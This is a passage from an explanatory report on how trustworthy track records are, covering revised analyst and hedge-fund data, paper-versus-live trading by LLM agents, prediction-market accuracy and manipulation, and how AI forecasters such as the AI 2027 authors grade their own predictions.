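| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 2,241 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 179 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 8,973 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,000 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 2,411 | 3,965 | 33,335 | 18,059 | 17.4% |
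| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 541 | 21.7% |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 121 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 32 | 1.6% |

In every download, bold recommendations, meaning those at least one notch away from the average of other analysts, were more likely than others to have changed. Analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had named as "all-stars" were overrepresented among the changes to the 2000 and 2001 downloads, and unrated analysts were overrepresented among the changes to the next three. Brokers that US regulators had penalised in a settlement with 12 firms were overrepresented at first and underrepresented later. The changes made past recommendations look less optimistic in four of the six comparisons and more optimistic in the other two.

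To measure the effect on performance, Ljungqvist and colleagues built a corrected version of the data. They started with the 2007 download, which the vendor, Thomson Financial, said it had cleared of the errors the researchers had found. They then reversed the rating changes that brokers had requested. Between 10% and 30% of the records in each earlier download differed from this corrected version.

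The errors sometimes made analysts look worse. Over the three days around an upgrade, stocks rose 3.02% on average in the corrected data but only 2.30% in the 2004 download. After downgrades, they fell 4.72% in the corrected data and 3.79% in the 2004 download. An investor who used the 2004 data to test a strategy of following analysts would have underestimated its profits.

But the errors also made past success seem to predict future success better than it did. Ljungqvist and colleagues ranked analysts every six months by how stocks had moved around their recent upgrades and downgrades, then compared the top and bottom fifths over the next six months. The top fifth did better by about 2.6 percentage points per recommendation in the corrected data and by 3.1 points in the 2002 download, which exaggerated the gap by 20.5%. The 2001 download exaggerated it by 15.0% and the 2004 download by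 7.5%, while the differences in the other three could have been due to chance. Analysts showed some lasting skill in every version of the data.

Thomson mostly blamed clerical errors. Brokers use their own terms for ratings, and Thomson kept a table that translated them into the five-point scale. When a broker's wording changed from "market perform" to "mkt. performer", say, a clerk might overwrite the old entry instead of adding a new one. The system could then no longer translate the broker's old "market perform" ratings, so they all disappeared from the next version. In September 2001, one broker lost 1,716 recommendations this way. Thomson restored them 14 months later, apparently without telling subscribers. One mistake could remove every "hold" or every "sell" that a broker had ever issued, which helps explain why accidental errors weren't random.

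Much of the large deletion between 2004 and 2005 occurred because Thomson removed the output of eight quantitative research groups, which it had included by mistake. Most of the missing names resulted from Thomson's 2003 attempt to reconcile its list of analysts with another database.

The altered ratings are closer to deliberate overwriting. Most came from brokers who had adopted a new rating scale and asked Thomson to convert their old recommendations to it. A broker may have a good reason to want one consistent scale, but the database then showed ratings that investors had not seen at the time. In response to the study, Thomson corrected its process and planned a version of the database that would preserve the original ratings.

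### Hedge funds that revise their past returns

Hedge funds supply their own performance records. *Change You Can Believe In?* (Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield, 2015) compared successive versions of public databases of the funds' monthly returns. Between 2007 and 2011, 44.9% of 12,128 funds changed at least one past return by 0.01 percentage points or more, and 21.3% changed one by at least a full percentage point, which is more than the average monthly return of 0.62% (Patton, 2016).

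Obvious typing errors, such as a wrong sign or swapped digits, explained less than 2% of the revisions. Some of the rest were probably honest corrections to early estimates, because funds often own assets that are hard to value. But almost half of the revisions changed returns that were more than a year old, and most estimates should have been final by then.

On average, the revisions lowered past returns. A fund can still benefit, because the first figures attract investors and the fund can correct them after the money has arrived. An earlier draft by Patton and colleagues (2012) describes an unnamed fund that reported a double-digit gain in late 2008, placing it in the top tenth of funds. A few months later the fund changed the gain to a large loss, and it closed in 2009.

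Managers may also have a financial reason to lower old returns. Many funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund's value passes its previous peak. Lowering the recorded peak lets the manager start collecting fees sooner. Patton and colleagues found that when funds with a high-water mark revised a return, they lowered it by 0.62 percentage points on average, while funds without one raised it by 0.40 points. This fits the explanation, although the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways.

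Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* replied that the changes were mostly "tinkering", and that investors expect preliminary figures to move a little. That is fair for small revisions, since half a percentage point in one month makes little difference to a long record. But mere tinkering should not predict a fund's later returns, and the revisions did. Patton and colleagues sorted funds by whether they had ever revised a past return, then compared how the two groups did afterward. The funds that had never revised did better by about 0.3 percentage points a month, or 3.6 points a year. Either dishonesty or careless management could explain the gap.

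## What changes when real money is at stake?

Traders who bet real money lose it when they are wrong. They also pay costs that a simulation can leave out, so simulated profits often shrink in a real market. The evidence that betting real money makes forecasts more accurate is weaker. In one well-known comparison, play-money traders predicted football results as well as people betting real money. Real money also gives people reasons to manipulate prices, trade on secret information and argue about the wording of a question.

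### Why paper profits shrink

Paper trading avoids the main weakness of a backtest, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices when a trader records today's trade. But a simulated trade still needs an assumed price. At any moment, a real market has a bid, the most anyone is offering to pay, and an ask, the least anyone will accept. Many simulators ignore the gap between them, called the spread, and use the midpoint or the latest price.

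Suppose a thinly traded share has a bid of $9.95 and an ask of $10.05. A simulator records a purchase of 1,000 shares at the midpoint, $10.00. Both prices then rise by 20 cents, and the simulator records a sale at the new midpoint, $10.20, for a gain of 2%.

A real buyer has to pay the ask. Only 400 shares are on offer at $10.05, and the next 600 cost $10.15. When the buyer sells, other traders will take 400 shares at $10.15, but the best bid for the remaining 600 is $10.05.

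| | On paper | With real orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 shares | $10,000 | $10,110 |
| Proceeds of the sale | $10,200 | $10,090 |
| Gain or loss | $200 | −$20 |

The spread accounts for $100 of the difference. The other $120 is price impact, the effect of the trader's own orders on the price. A fee of 0.1% on each trade would double the loss to about $40. Someone who traded only 400 shares would have had no price impact and kept a gain of 1% before fees, so a strategy that works with small sums can fail with large ones.

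Simulators also tend to assume that every order goes through. In a real market, an offer to buy at a fixed price is most likely to find a seller when the price is about to fall, so the trader gets more of the bad trades and misses some of the good ones.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a paper-trading engine with several of these faults. It filled orders at the live price and left out the periodic payments that holders of some cryptocurrency contracts make to each other. When traders borrow to make larger bets, an exchange closes a position once losses have used up most of their deposit. The engine closed positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange did, so a paper position could survive a dip that would have wiped out a real one.

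A paper trader who loses everything can open a new account for free. Someone trading real money can also hide failed accounts, but has to put up more money for each new one. Real losses also hurt, so a person who would calmly hold a position through a 40% loss in a paper account might sell at the bottom if it were their savings. That pain doesn't affect an AI agent's own trades, but its owner might switch it off after a bad week.

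### AI trading agents with simulated and real money

Researchers who test trading agents built on language models often say little about trading costs. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, 14 of which needed to account for these costs. Seven of the 14 gave no information about them, and the other seven gave incomplete information. The paper also cites a reproduction of one agent on five stocks, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 studies by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, and poor documentation doesn't prove that a result is inflated.

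*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that ignoring costs matters more because they don't reduce every agent's returns equally. An agent that trades every hour pays the spread far more often than one that trades once a month, so costs can change which agent looks best.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested four AI methods for trading cryptocurrencies in a backtest, in paper trading on an exchange and with real money, all over the same four weeks (24 August to 21 September 2026). One method used Qwen, a language model, and the others were smaller machine-learning models that traded on price data.

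| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |

Three of the four models did worse with real money than in paper trading, and the average shortfall was 2.8 percentage points. Only Qwen made a profit. Buying and holding Bitcoin would have returned 11.63%.

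Fees don't explain the shortfall, because Yu and colleagues applied the same fee rates throughout. The gap between the price a method aimed for and the price it got was nearly six times as large with real money, at about 0.19% against 0.03%. (These figures use the units in the paper's tables, but its text gives numbers ten times as large.) But Qwen had the biggest shortfall and the smallest price gap of the four, so something else probably contributed. A language model can make different decisions when run twice on the same information, so part of the difference may be chance.

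That test was small, with four methods over four weeks, and more realistic conditions didn't always lower returns. In a longer trial of 14 methods, ten did better in paper trading than in a backtest of the same dates. Delays in that trial were long enough to raise or lower returns. The more elaborate language-model agents took almost nine minutes on average to complete a trade after deciding on it.

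AI models have also traded real money on prediction markets. *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that one group of models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi, a US prediction market, between 9 February and 9 March 2026. The same group lost only 1.1% over those dates on Polymarket, a rival site. The models searched for their own markets on Polymarket, and the researchers could not tell whether the smaller loss came from good choices or more favourable prices. Newer models have come out since, but the results show how much a trading record can depend on the site.

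Some live results are more encouraging. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concluded that language-model agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time". One of its agents gained 39.66% on the cryptocurrency Ether, but the same agent lost money on Bitcoin. According to Xu and colleagues, the study tested four agent designs with each of five language models on four assets. That gives at least 80 results, so the best should look impressive even without skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that a rising market also makes any agent that mostly buys look better. A falling market makes such an agent look worse. In a live test called DeepFund, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, but the US stock market fell 6.9% in that time, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

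### Does money make forecasts more accurate?

Many economists expect people to forecast better when they bet their own money. In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested this on 208 American football games. At noon on the day of each game, they recorded prices from TradeSports, where traders bet real money, and NewsFutures, where traders bet play money.

The two markets were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.22. Their prices differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, so neither could have been much better than the other. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks the play-money market was 11th and the real-money market 12th. (The lead author ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, though the prices and outcomes are easy to check.)

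Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also lets wealthy people who predict badly move prices, whereas play-money traders can get rich only by predicting well. They also warned that football is a special case because newspapers and bookmakers provide plenty of free information about it. A later statistical comparison supports this caution. It found real-money markets significantly more accurate on questions outside sport, so money probably matters more when good information takes work to find.

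Other experiments compared play-money markets with polls, in which forecasters state probabilities and receive a Brier score. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and asked them about 261 world events. Market prices beat a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for underconfidence or overconfidence. The team polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions.

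*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 136 questions with a different type of market and separated the top 2% of forecasters from everyone else. The table gives Brier scores on the doubled scale.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The small advantage for polls could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Using top forecasters improved scores by about three times as much as using polls did, even though the ordinary groups had over three times as many people. The comparison between systems is less reliable for the top forecasters, because most of them had chosen their system or stayed in the one they knew.

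Market prices can also leave out information that people will give when asked. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with traders' stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone.

Everyone in these studies had something to lose, even if it was only a rank, so the studies don't show that predictions are just as good when nothing is at stake. NewsFutures traders couldn't lose money, and the site even gave more play money to anyone who ran low. But they could see their balances rise and fall, and the richest could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Public leaderboards ranked the forecasters in the polls and markets that Atanasov and colleagues studied, and the top 2% received invitations to join an elite group.

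The studies therefore test how money affects forecasts that are already scored. They don't show how people forecast when they expect no score, which is usual for pundits and chief executives. To test that, researchers would have to score one group's forecasts without telling its members beforehand.

### How losses help and harm a market

Losses can make a market more accurate by taking influence away from bad forecasters. Suppose two traders start with $100 each. One always believes that an event has a 70% chance and the other always believes 50%. If both choose their bets to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 60%. If the event happens, the first trader's wealth becomes

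$$100 \times \frac{0.7}{0.6} \approx \$117,$$

and the second trader has $83 left. The next price is about 62%, because the first trader now has more influence. If such events really do happen 70% of the time, the price gradually approaches 70%. Play money works in the same way, though topping up the losers weakens the effect.

A prediction market only moves money between its traders, so skilled traders can profit only if others lose. Marginal Revolution's *Five open questions about prediction markets* (2006) doubted that enough uninformed people would join, because gamblers could have more fun elsewhere and investors could expect better returns from shares. If the losers leave, the winners have less reason to stay, and the market becomes thin, with few traders and few offers.

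Markets with few traders can be less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people to a market where they traded with each other or to one with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. The market with the program had the better Brier score over 147 questions, 0.211 against 0.245 (lower is better). The market without it did worst on some of the questions with fewer than 100 traders, but its performance was only weakly related to the number of traders.

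### What does it cost to move a price?

An automated market maker also makes it possible to calculate the cost of manipulating a price. In the version that Atanasov and colleagues used, which the economist Robin Hanson designed, the price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes is

$$\text{price} = \frac{e^{q_y/b}}{e^{q_y/b} + e^{q_n/b}},$$

where $q_y$ and $q_n$ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought. The operator chooses $b$, and a larger $b$ makes the price harder to move.

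With $b = 250$, the value in the experiment, raising the price from 50% to 80% requires buying $250 \ln 4 \approx 347$ contracts, which cost $229 in total. If the event's true chance is 50%, those contracts pay back $173 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose $56. Anyone who pushes the price back to 50% can expect to gain the same $56.

In theory, then, manipulation attracts people who correct it, but $56 is poor pay for a skilled forecaster, who would first have to notice the distortion and work out the true probability. In a market 100 times as deep, the manipulator's expected loss would rise to about $5,600. A company that wanted to look like the favourite to release the best AI model could see that as cheap advertising, although the larger reward would also attract more people to correct the price.

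Someone could also influence a price without buying anything. In July 2026, Fortune reported that a "mistake" post on social media had "turbocharged" a $245 million wager involving the basketball player LeBron James and the Miami Heat. A misleading post can make money for anyone who bought beforehand, even if its writer didn't intend that.

### Insiders and disputed wording

In August 2026 Kalshi cracked down on insider trading, according to Fortune. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column about prediction markets, argues that insider trading is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers", because insiders make prices more accurate. This is probably right for a single market, but outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, which leaves the market thinner.

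Markets on AI events are especially exposed to insider trading and manipulation. Many employees of an AI company may know when it plans to release a model, and a few of them can change the date. An employee who has bet that the model won't be released before October has a reason to delay it. Inside information also makes a trading record misleading, since a trader who made a fortune on release dates may have no skill at forecasting anything else. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says its tool for finding good bets on Kalshi skips markets where the company worries that other traders have inside information.

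Disputes about wording affect prices too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will do what a contract describes, in the ordinary sense of the words, and a 10% chance that the market's judges will rule the other way on a technicality. The contract is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

so a reader who takes the price as the probability of the event will be six points too low. Traders can also profit by studying the rules more closely than others do, without knowing anything more about AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria". The blog's *Mantic Monday* column was more forgiving and thought the markets had handled disputed resolutions about as well as possible.

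### Why markets struggle with distant questions

A trader who buys a contract on an event five years away can't use that money for anything else until the event happens or the trader sells. If a safe investment pays 5% a year, $1 in five years is worth 78 cents today.

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years. A "yes" contract, which pays $1 if it happens, is worth about 8 cents today. A "no" contract is worth about 71 cents, so betting against the event pays only if "yes" costs more than 29 cents. When "yes" costs between 8 and 29 cents, nobody has a reason to hold either contract until it settles, so the price can stay at 25 cents for years even though everyone thinks the chance is 10%.

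Page and Clemen (2013) modelled this effect and concluded that long waits make contracts on unlikely events too expensive. They also studied real prices in markets that lasted more than a month and showed that the time value of money limits how much traders can earn by correcting the bias. A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up.

Some questions don't suit a market, no matter how long people are willing to wait. Alexander notes that markets can only pay out on observable events, so they can't directly settle whether a policy caused an outcome. They also tend to cover subjects that interest many gamblers.

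### Turning $35 into $2 million

Companies that sell AI forecasts have begun to cite trading profits as proof of skill. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander wrote that one company's founder told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder told him that their company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both. He also wrote that a company called Preseen claimed to have multiplied its money on Kalshi by 100,000, apparently referring to the first claim. But $2 million is only about 57,000 times $35, so at least one of the figures is inexact.

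Luck alone is an unlikely explanation if the account is what it seems. Suppose every price on Kalshi were exactly right and trading were free. Accounts that started with $35 would then still hold $35 on average, whatever betting system they used, and at most one in 57,000 could reach $2 million. A founder who secretly ran 100 such accounts would have at most about a one in 570 chance of any reaching that amount.

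Later deposits would weaken the evidence of skill much more than hidden accounts would. If the founder had added $200,000 along the way, the account would have grown less than tenfold after that deposit, and a gambler relying on luck alone has up to a one in ten chance of making ten times their money. Readers may also be hearing only from the luckiest of many companies.

Skill could produce the result in theory. Suppose the AI repeatedly finds contracts priced at 50 cents that have a 60% chance of paying out, and bets 20% of its account each time, which gives the fastest long-run growth. The account then grows by about 2% per bet and needs roughly 540 bets to reach $2 million, or two to three a day for seven months. That is a large edge to find so often, but it isn't absurd. Bet size is the harder problem, because once the account holds $1 million, each bet is $200,000, which would move the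 price in a thin market. Growth should slow as the account gets bigger.

With a 60% chance of winning each bet, the founder should also expect about three runs of five or more losses in 540 bets, and each run would cut the account by at least two thirds. A record with no such runs would suggest that the founder had left something out, or had made the money by something other than this kind of forecasting, such as buying a contract on one site and selling it for more on another.

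To judge the claim, a reader would need the full history of every account the founder or company controlled, including the failed ones, with each deposit and withdrawal and the date, price and size of every trade. The reader would also need to know which markets the AI traded, because a profit from inside information or a disputed rule doesn't show that the AI can forecast.

The other claim, from FutureSearch, is harder to interpret. Its portfolio is market-neutral, meaning it balances bets on some shares rising against bets on others falling, so market-wide movements roughly cancel out. The natural comparison is therefore a safe asset rather than the stock market. If the portfolio's returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, luck alone would put it 25 percentage points ahead of a safe asset in about one year out of ten. Alexander acknowledged that the result could be luck, but added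 that the company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. That would be better evidence if readers could see those records too. They would also need to allow for the markets its tool skips, since avoiding bad bets is a useful trading skill but doesn't show how well the AI would forecast those questions.

Even a complete trading history is a noisy measure of forecasting skill, because one large bet can decide the total. When Atanasov and colleagues compared ordinary forecasters' rankings from one season to the next, the correlation was 0.20 for market earnings and 0.38 for Brier scores. Earnings still carried some information, since the top market traders were as accurate as the newly chosen top poll forecasters when both groups later gave probabilities. A company would give better evidence that its AI can forecast if, besides reporting profits, it published the AI's probabilities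 before the outcomes were known.

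## How reliable are the records of people who forecast AI progress?

People who forecast AI progress have predicted the next year's benchmark scores fairly well and AI's effects, such as its revenue, less well. None of them has a record yet on when AI will outperform people at nearly everything, the question many of them care about most. Their records are hard to compare because some write their own questions and grade their own answers, while others answer questions that someone else sets and resolves.

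### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Many people read it because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that a reader could mistake the older scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". But readers heard about the 2021 scenario partly because its predictions had held up well. AI 2027 is a better test because people were paying attention to it before anyone knew the outcome.

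In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions from its own AI 2027 scenario and put every quantitative prediction and its outcome in a public spreadsheet. It estimated a pace for each one, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

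That figure depends on how the authors averaged. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred to average within categories first, because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. Suppose the seven compute predictions averaged 95% and the other eight averaged 57.5%. The mean of all 15 would be 75%. If compute were only one of six categories, and the other five averaged 57.5%, the mean across categories would be 64%.

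They had a good reason for choosing this method, and the choice made their forecast look worse. But they don't seem to have fixed the method in advance, and it affects the conclusion. The scenario placed the start of takeoff at the beginning of 2027. It would move to late 2027 at 65% of the predicted pace, or to around May 2027 at 84%.

The choice of baseline also affects how accurate a forecast looks. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the longest coding tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Progress on this measure was 104% of the pace in a typical AI-2027-speed run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they originally showed, which contained an error. They reported both figures.

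A critic at the blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% hid the most important failure, which was on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The authors' own grade for uplift was only 17%. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Suppose they had expected uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal speed, but it really rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The increase would be 17% of the predicted rise if measured from 1.2, but 67% if measured from 1.05. The critic accepted the explanation and corrected the post. The low grade is still fair for the forecast as published, since a wrong starting point is also an error.

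Self-grading didn't make the authors unusually lenient. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind. Over roughly six months, that is more than 80% of the predicted pace.

### What changed in August 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged. Some of the rise reflects real progress, such as AI companies' revenue moving further ahead of the scenario. But the set of predictions also changed, because the authors dropped their mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions as too old.

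Dropping the benchmarks probably raised the average. On one of them, the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Most of the compute predictions were on pace, so dropping them may have lowered the average. The authors also left out a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power, because they lacked data, and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems.

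Their biggest miss was a survey measure of how much attention the public paid to AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments, Kokotajlo suggested that perhaps they should have left it out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. He may be right, but he said so after the prediction had failed, and leaving it out would have raised the pace.

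In the same update, the authors clarified that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. They decided that a forecast that excluded such delays would be more informative.

Assuming that nobody slows AI down changes both a forecast's numbers and how it can be scored. Suppose an author sees a 50% chance of some milestone by 2029 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The conditional forecast is 50%, but the overall chance of the milestone by 2029 is 40%. If a slowdown does occur, the conditional forecast can't be scored because its condition wasn't met. Someone would also have to decide whether a mild slowdown counts. The authors now urge companies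 to pause, which would make their own forecasts unscorable.

### Moving timelines

The authors also keep a dated log of their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI.

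| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither author's median was 2027 when they published AI 2027, according to the log. They set the scenario in the single most likely year, which can be earlier than the median when a forecaster thinks AGI might also take decades. Several newspapers later compared that year with a new median and so exaggerated how far the authors had moved. Kokotajlo's median did move later in the nine months after publication, by about two and a half years.

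The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. The authors found it somewhat encouraging that three forecasting methods had given similar dates, but they had chosen the inputs to all three, so the agreement was weak evidence.

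Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

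The authors reported this miss themselves, and anyone can check the earlier forecasts. The miss is also unusual because the "outcome" was itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Readers should be careful about giving credit for the final answer, because the two authors have between them had medians in almost every year from 2027 to 2035. If AGI arrives in 2027, many people will remember the scenario's title and forget that at the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. A fair score would cover the whole period, as Metaculus's scores do.

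### Other people who grade themselves

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which its authors grade in the following edition. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. That is a success rate of 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The authors don't edit old predictions, publish a reason for each verdict, and have graded every prediction that has come due.

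A partial hit is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, so a strict judge would call it a miss. The scoring of partials matters most in the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. Its score is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit. The authors advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

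Even the strict 48% is hard to interpret without probabilities. If a well-informed reader would have given each prediction a 30% chance, 33 hits is much better than the 21 they would have expected. If they would have given each a 50% chance, 33 is about what they would have expected. The authors say most of their predictions were long shots, but they chose the predictions themselves, and no rival made forecasts for the same list.

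Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, graded his own predictions much more favorably than outside volunteers did. In 2010 he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in a book he wrote in the late 1990s, and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Armstrong divided the book into 172 predictions, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the gap probably comes from how generously each grader read vague wording.

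Forecasters' apparent accuracy also depends on which predictions outside graders choose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI, including Kurzweil's still-open prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Only one of the five settled predictions came true. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list chosen this way will probably make forecasters look less accurate than they are.

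The Ledger's criteria can also differ from what people said. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger marked this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. This growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether AI read scans better than radiologists did.

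The Ledger and the AI Futures Project graded similar predictions about 2025 differently. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the Ledger marked this as a miss. AI 2027 predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025, and the AI Futures Project graded the passage "fairly accurate", citing the rapid growth of the coding agent Claude Code.

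### Forecasts on questions that someone else set

In the AI 2025 survey, 421 people answered the same questions about what would happen by the end of 2025. AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, ran the survey, and Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column of the table covers people who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

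| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
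| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On average, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%, although only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges. The revenue forecasts were the worst. The starting figure was partly out of date, but that explains little of the error. With the correct figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion.

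Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to say much about skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

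Even fixed questions left the organisers some discretion. They resolved RE-Bench on five of its seven tasks, using Gemini 3 Pro, although newer models might have done better. The starting figure for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests and the final one from Epoch's, which tend to give lower scores. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July. Respondents also had different information, because some forecast before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and others afterward.

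The respondents weren't typical of AI experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Less enthusiastic forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to advances that AI later made.

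| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were also wrong, but by less. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so this table alone could mislead readers into thinking that the experts are better forecasters than superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts made the larger errors. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was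 0.01 million.

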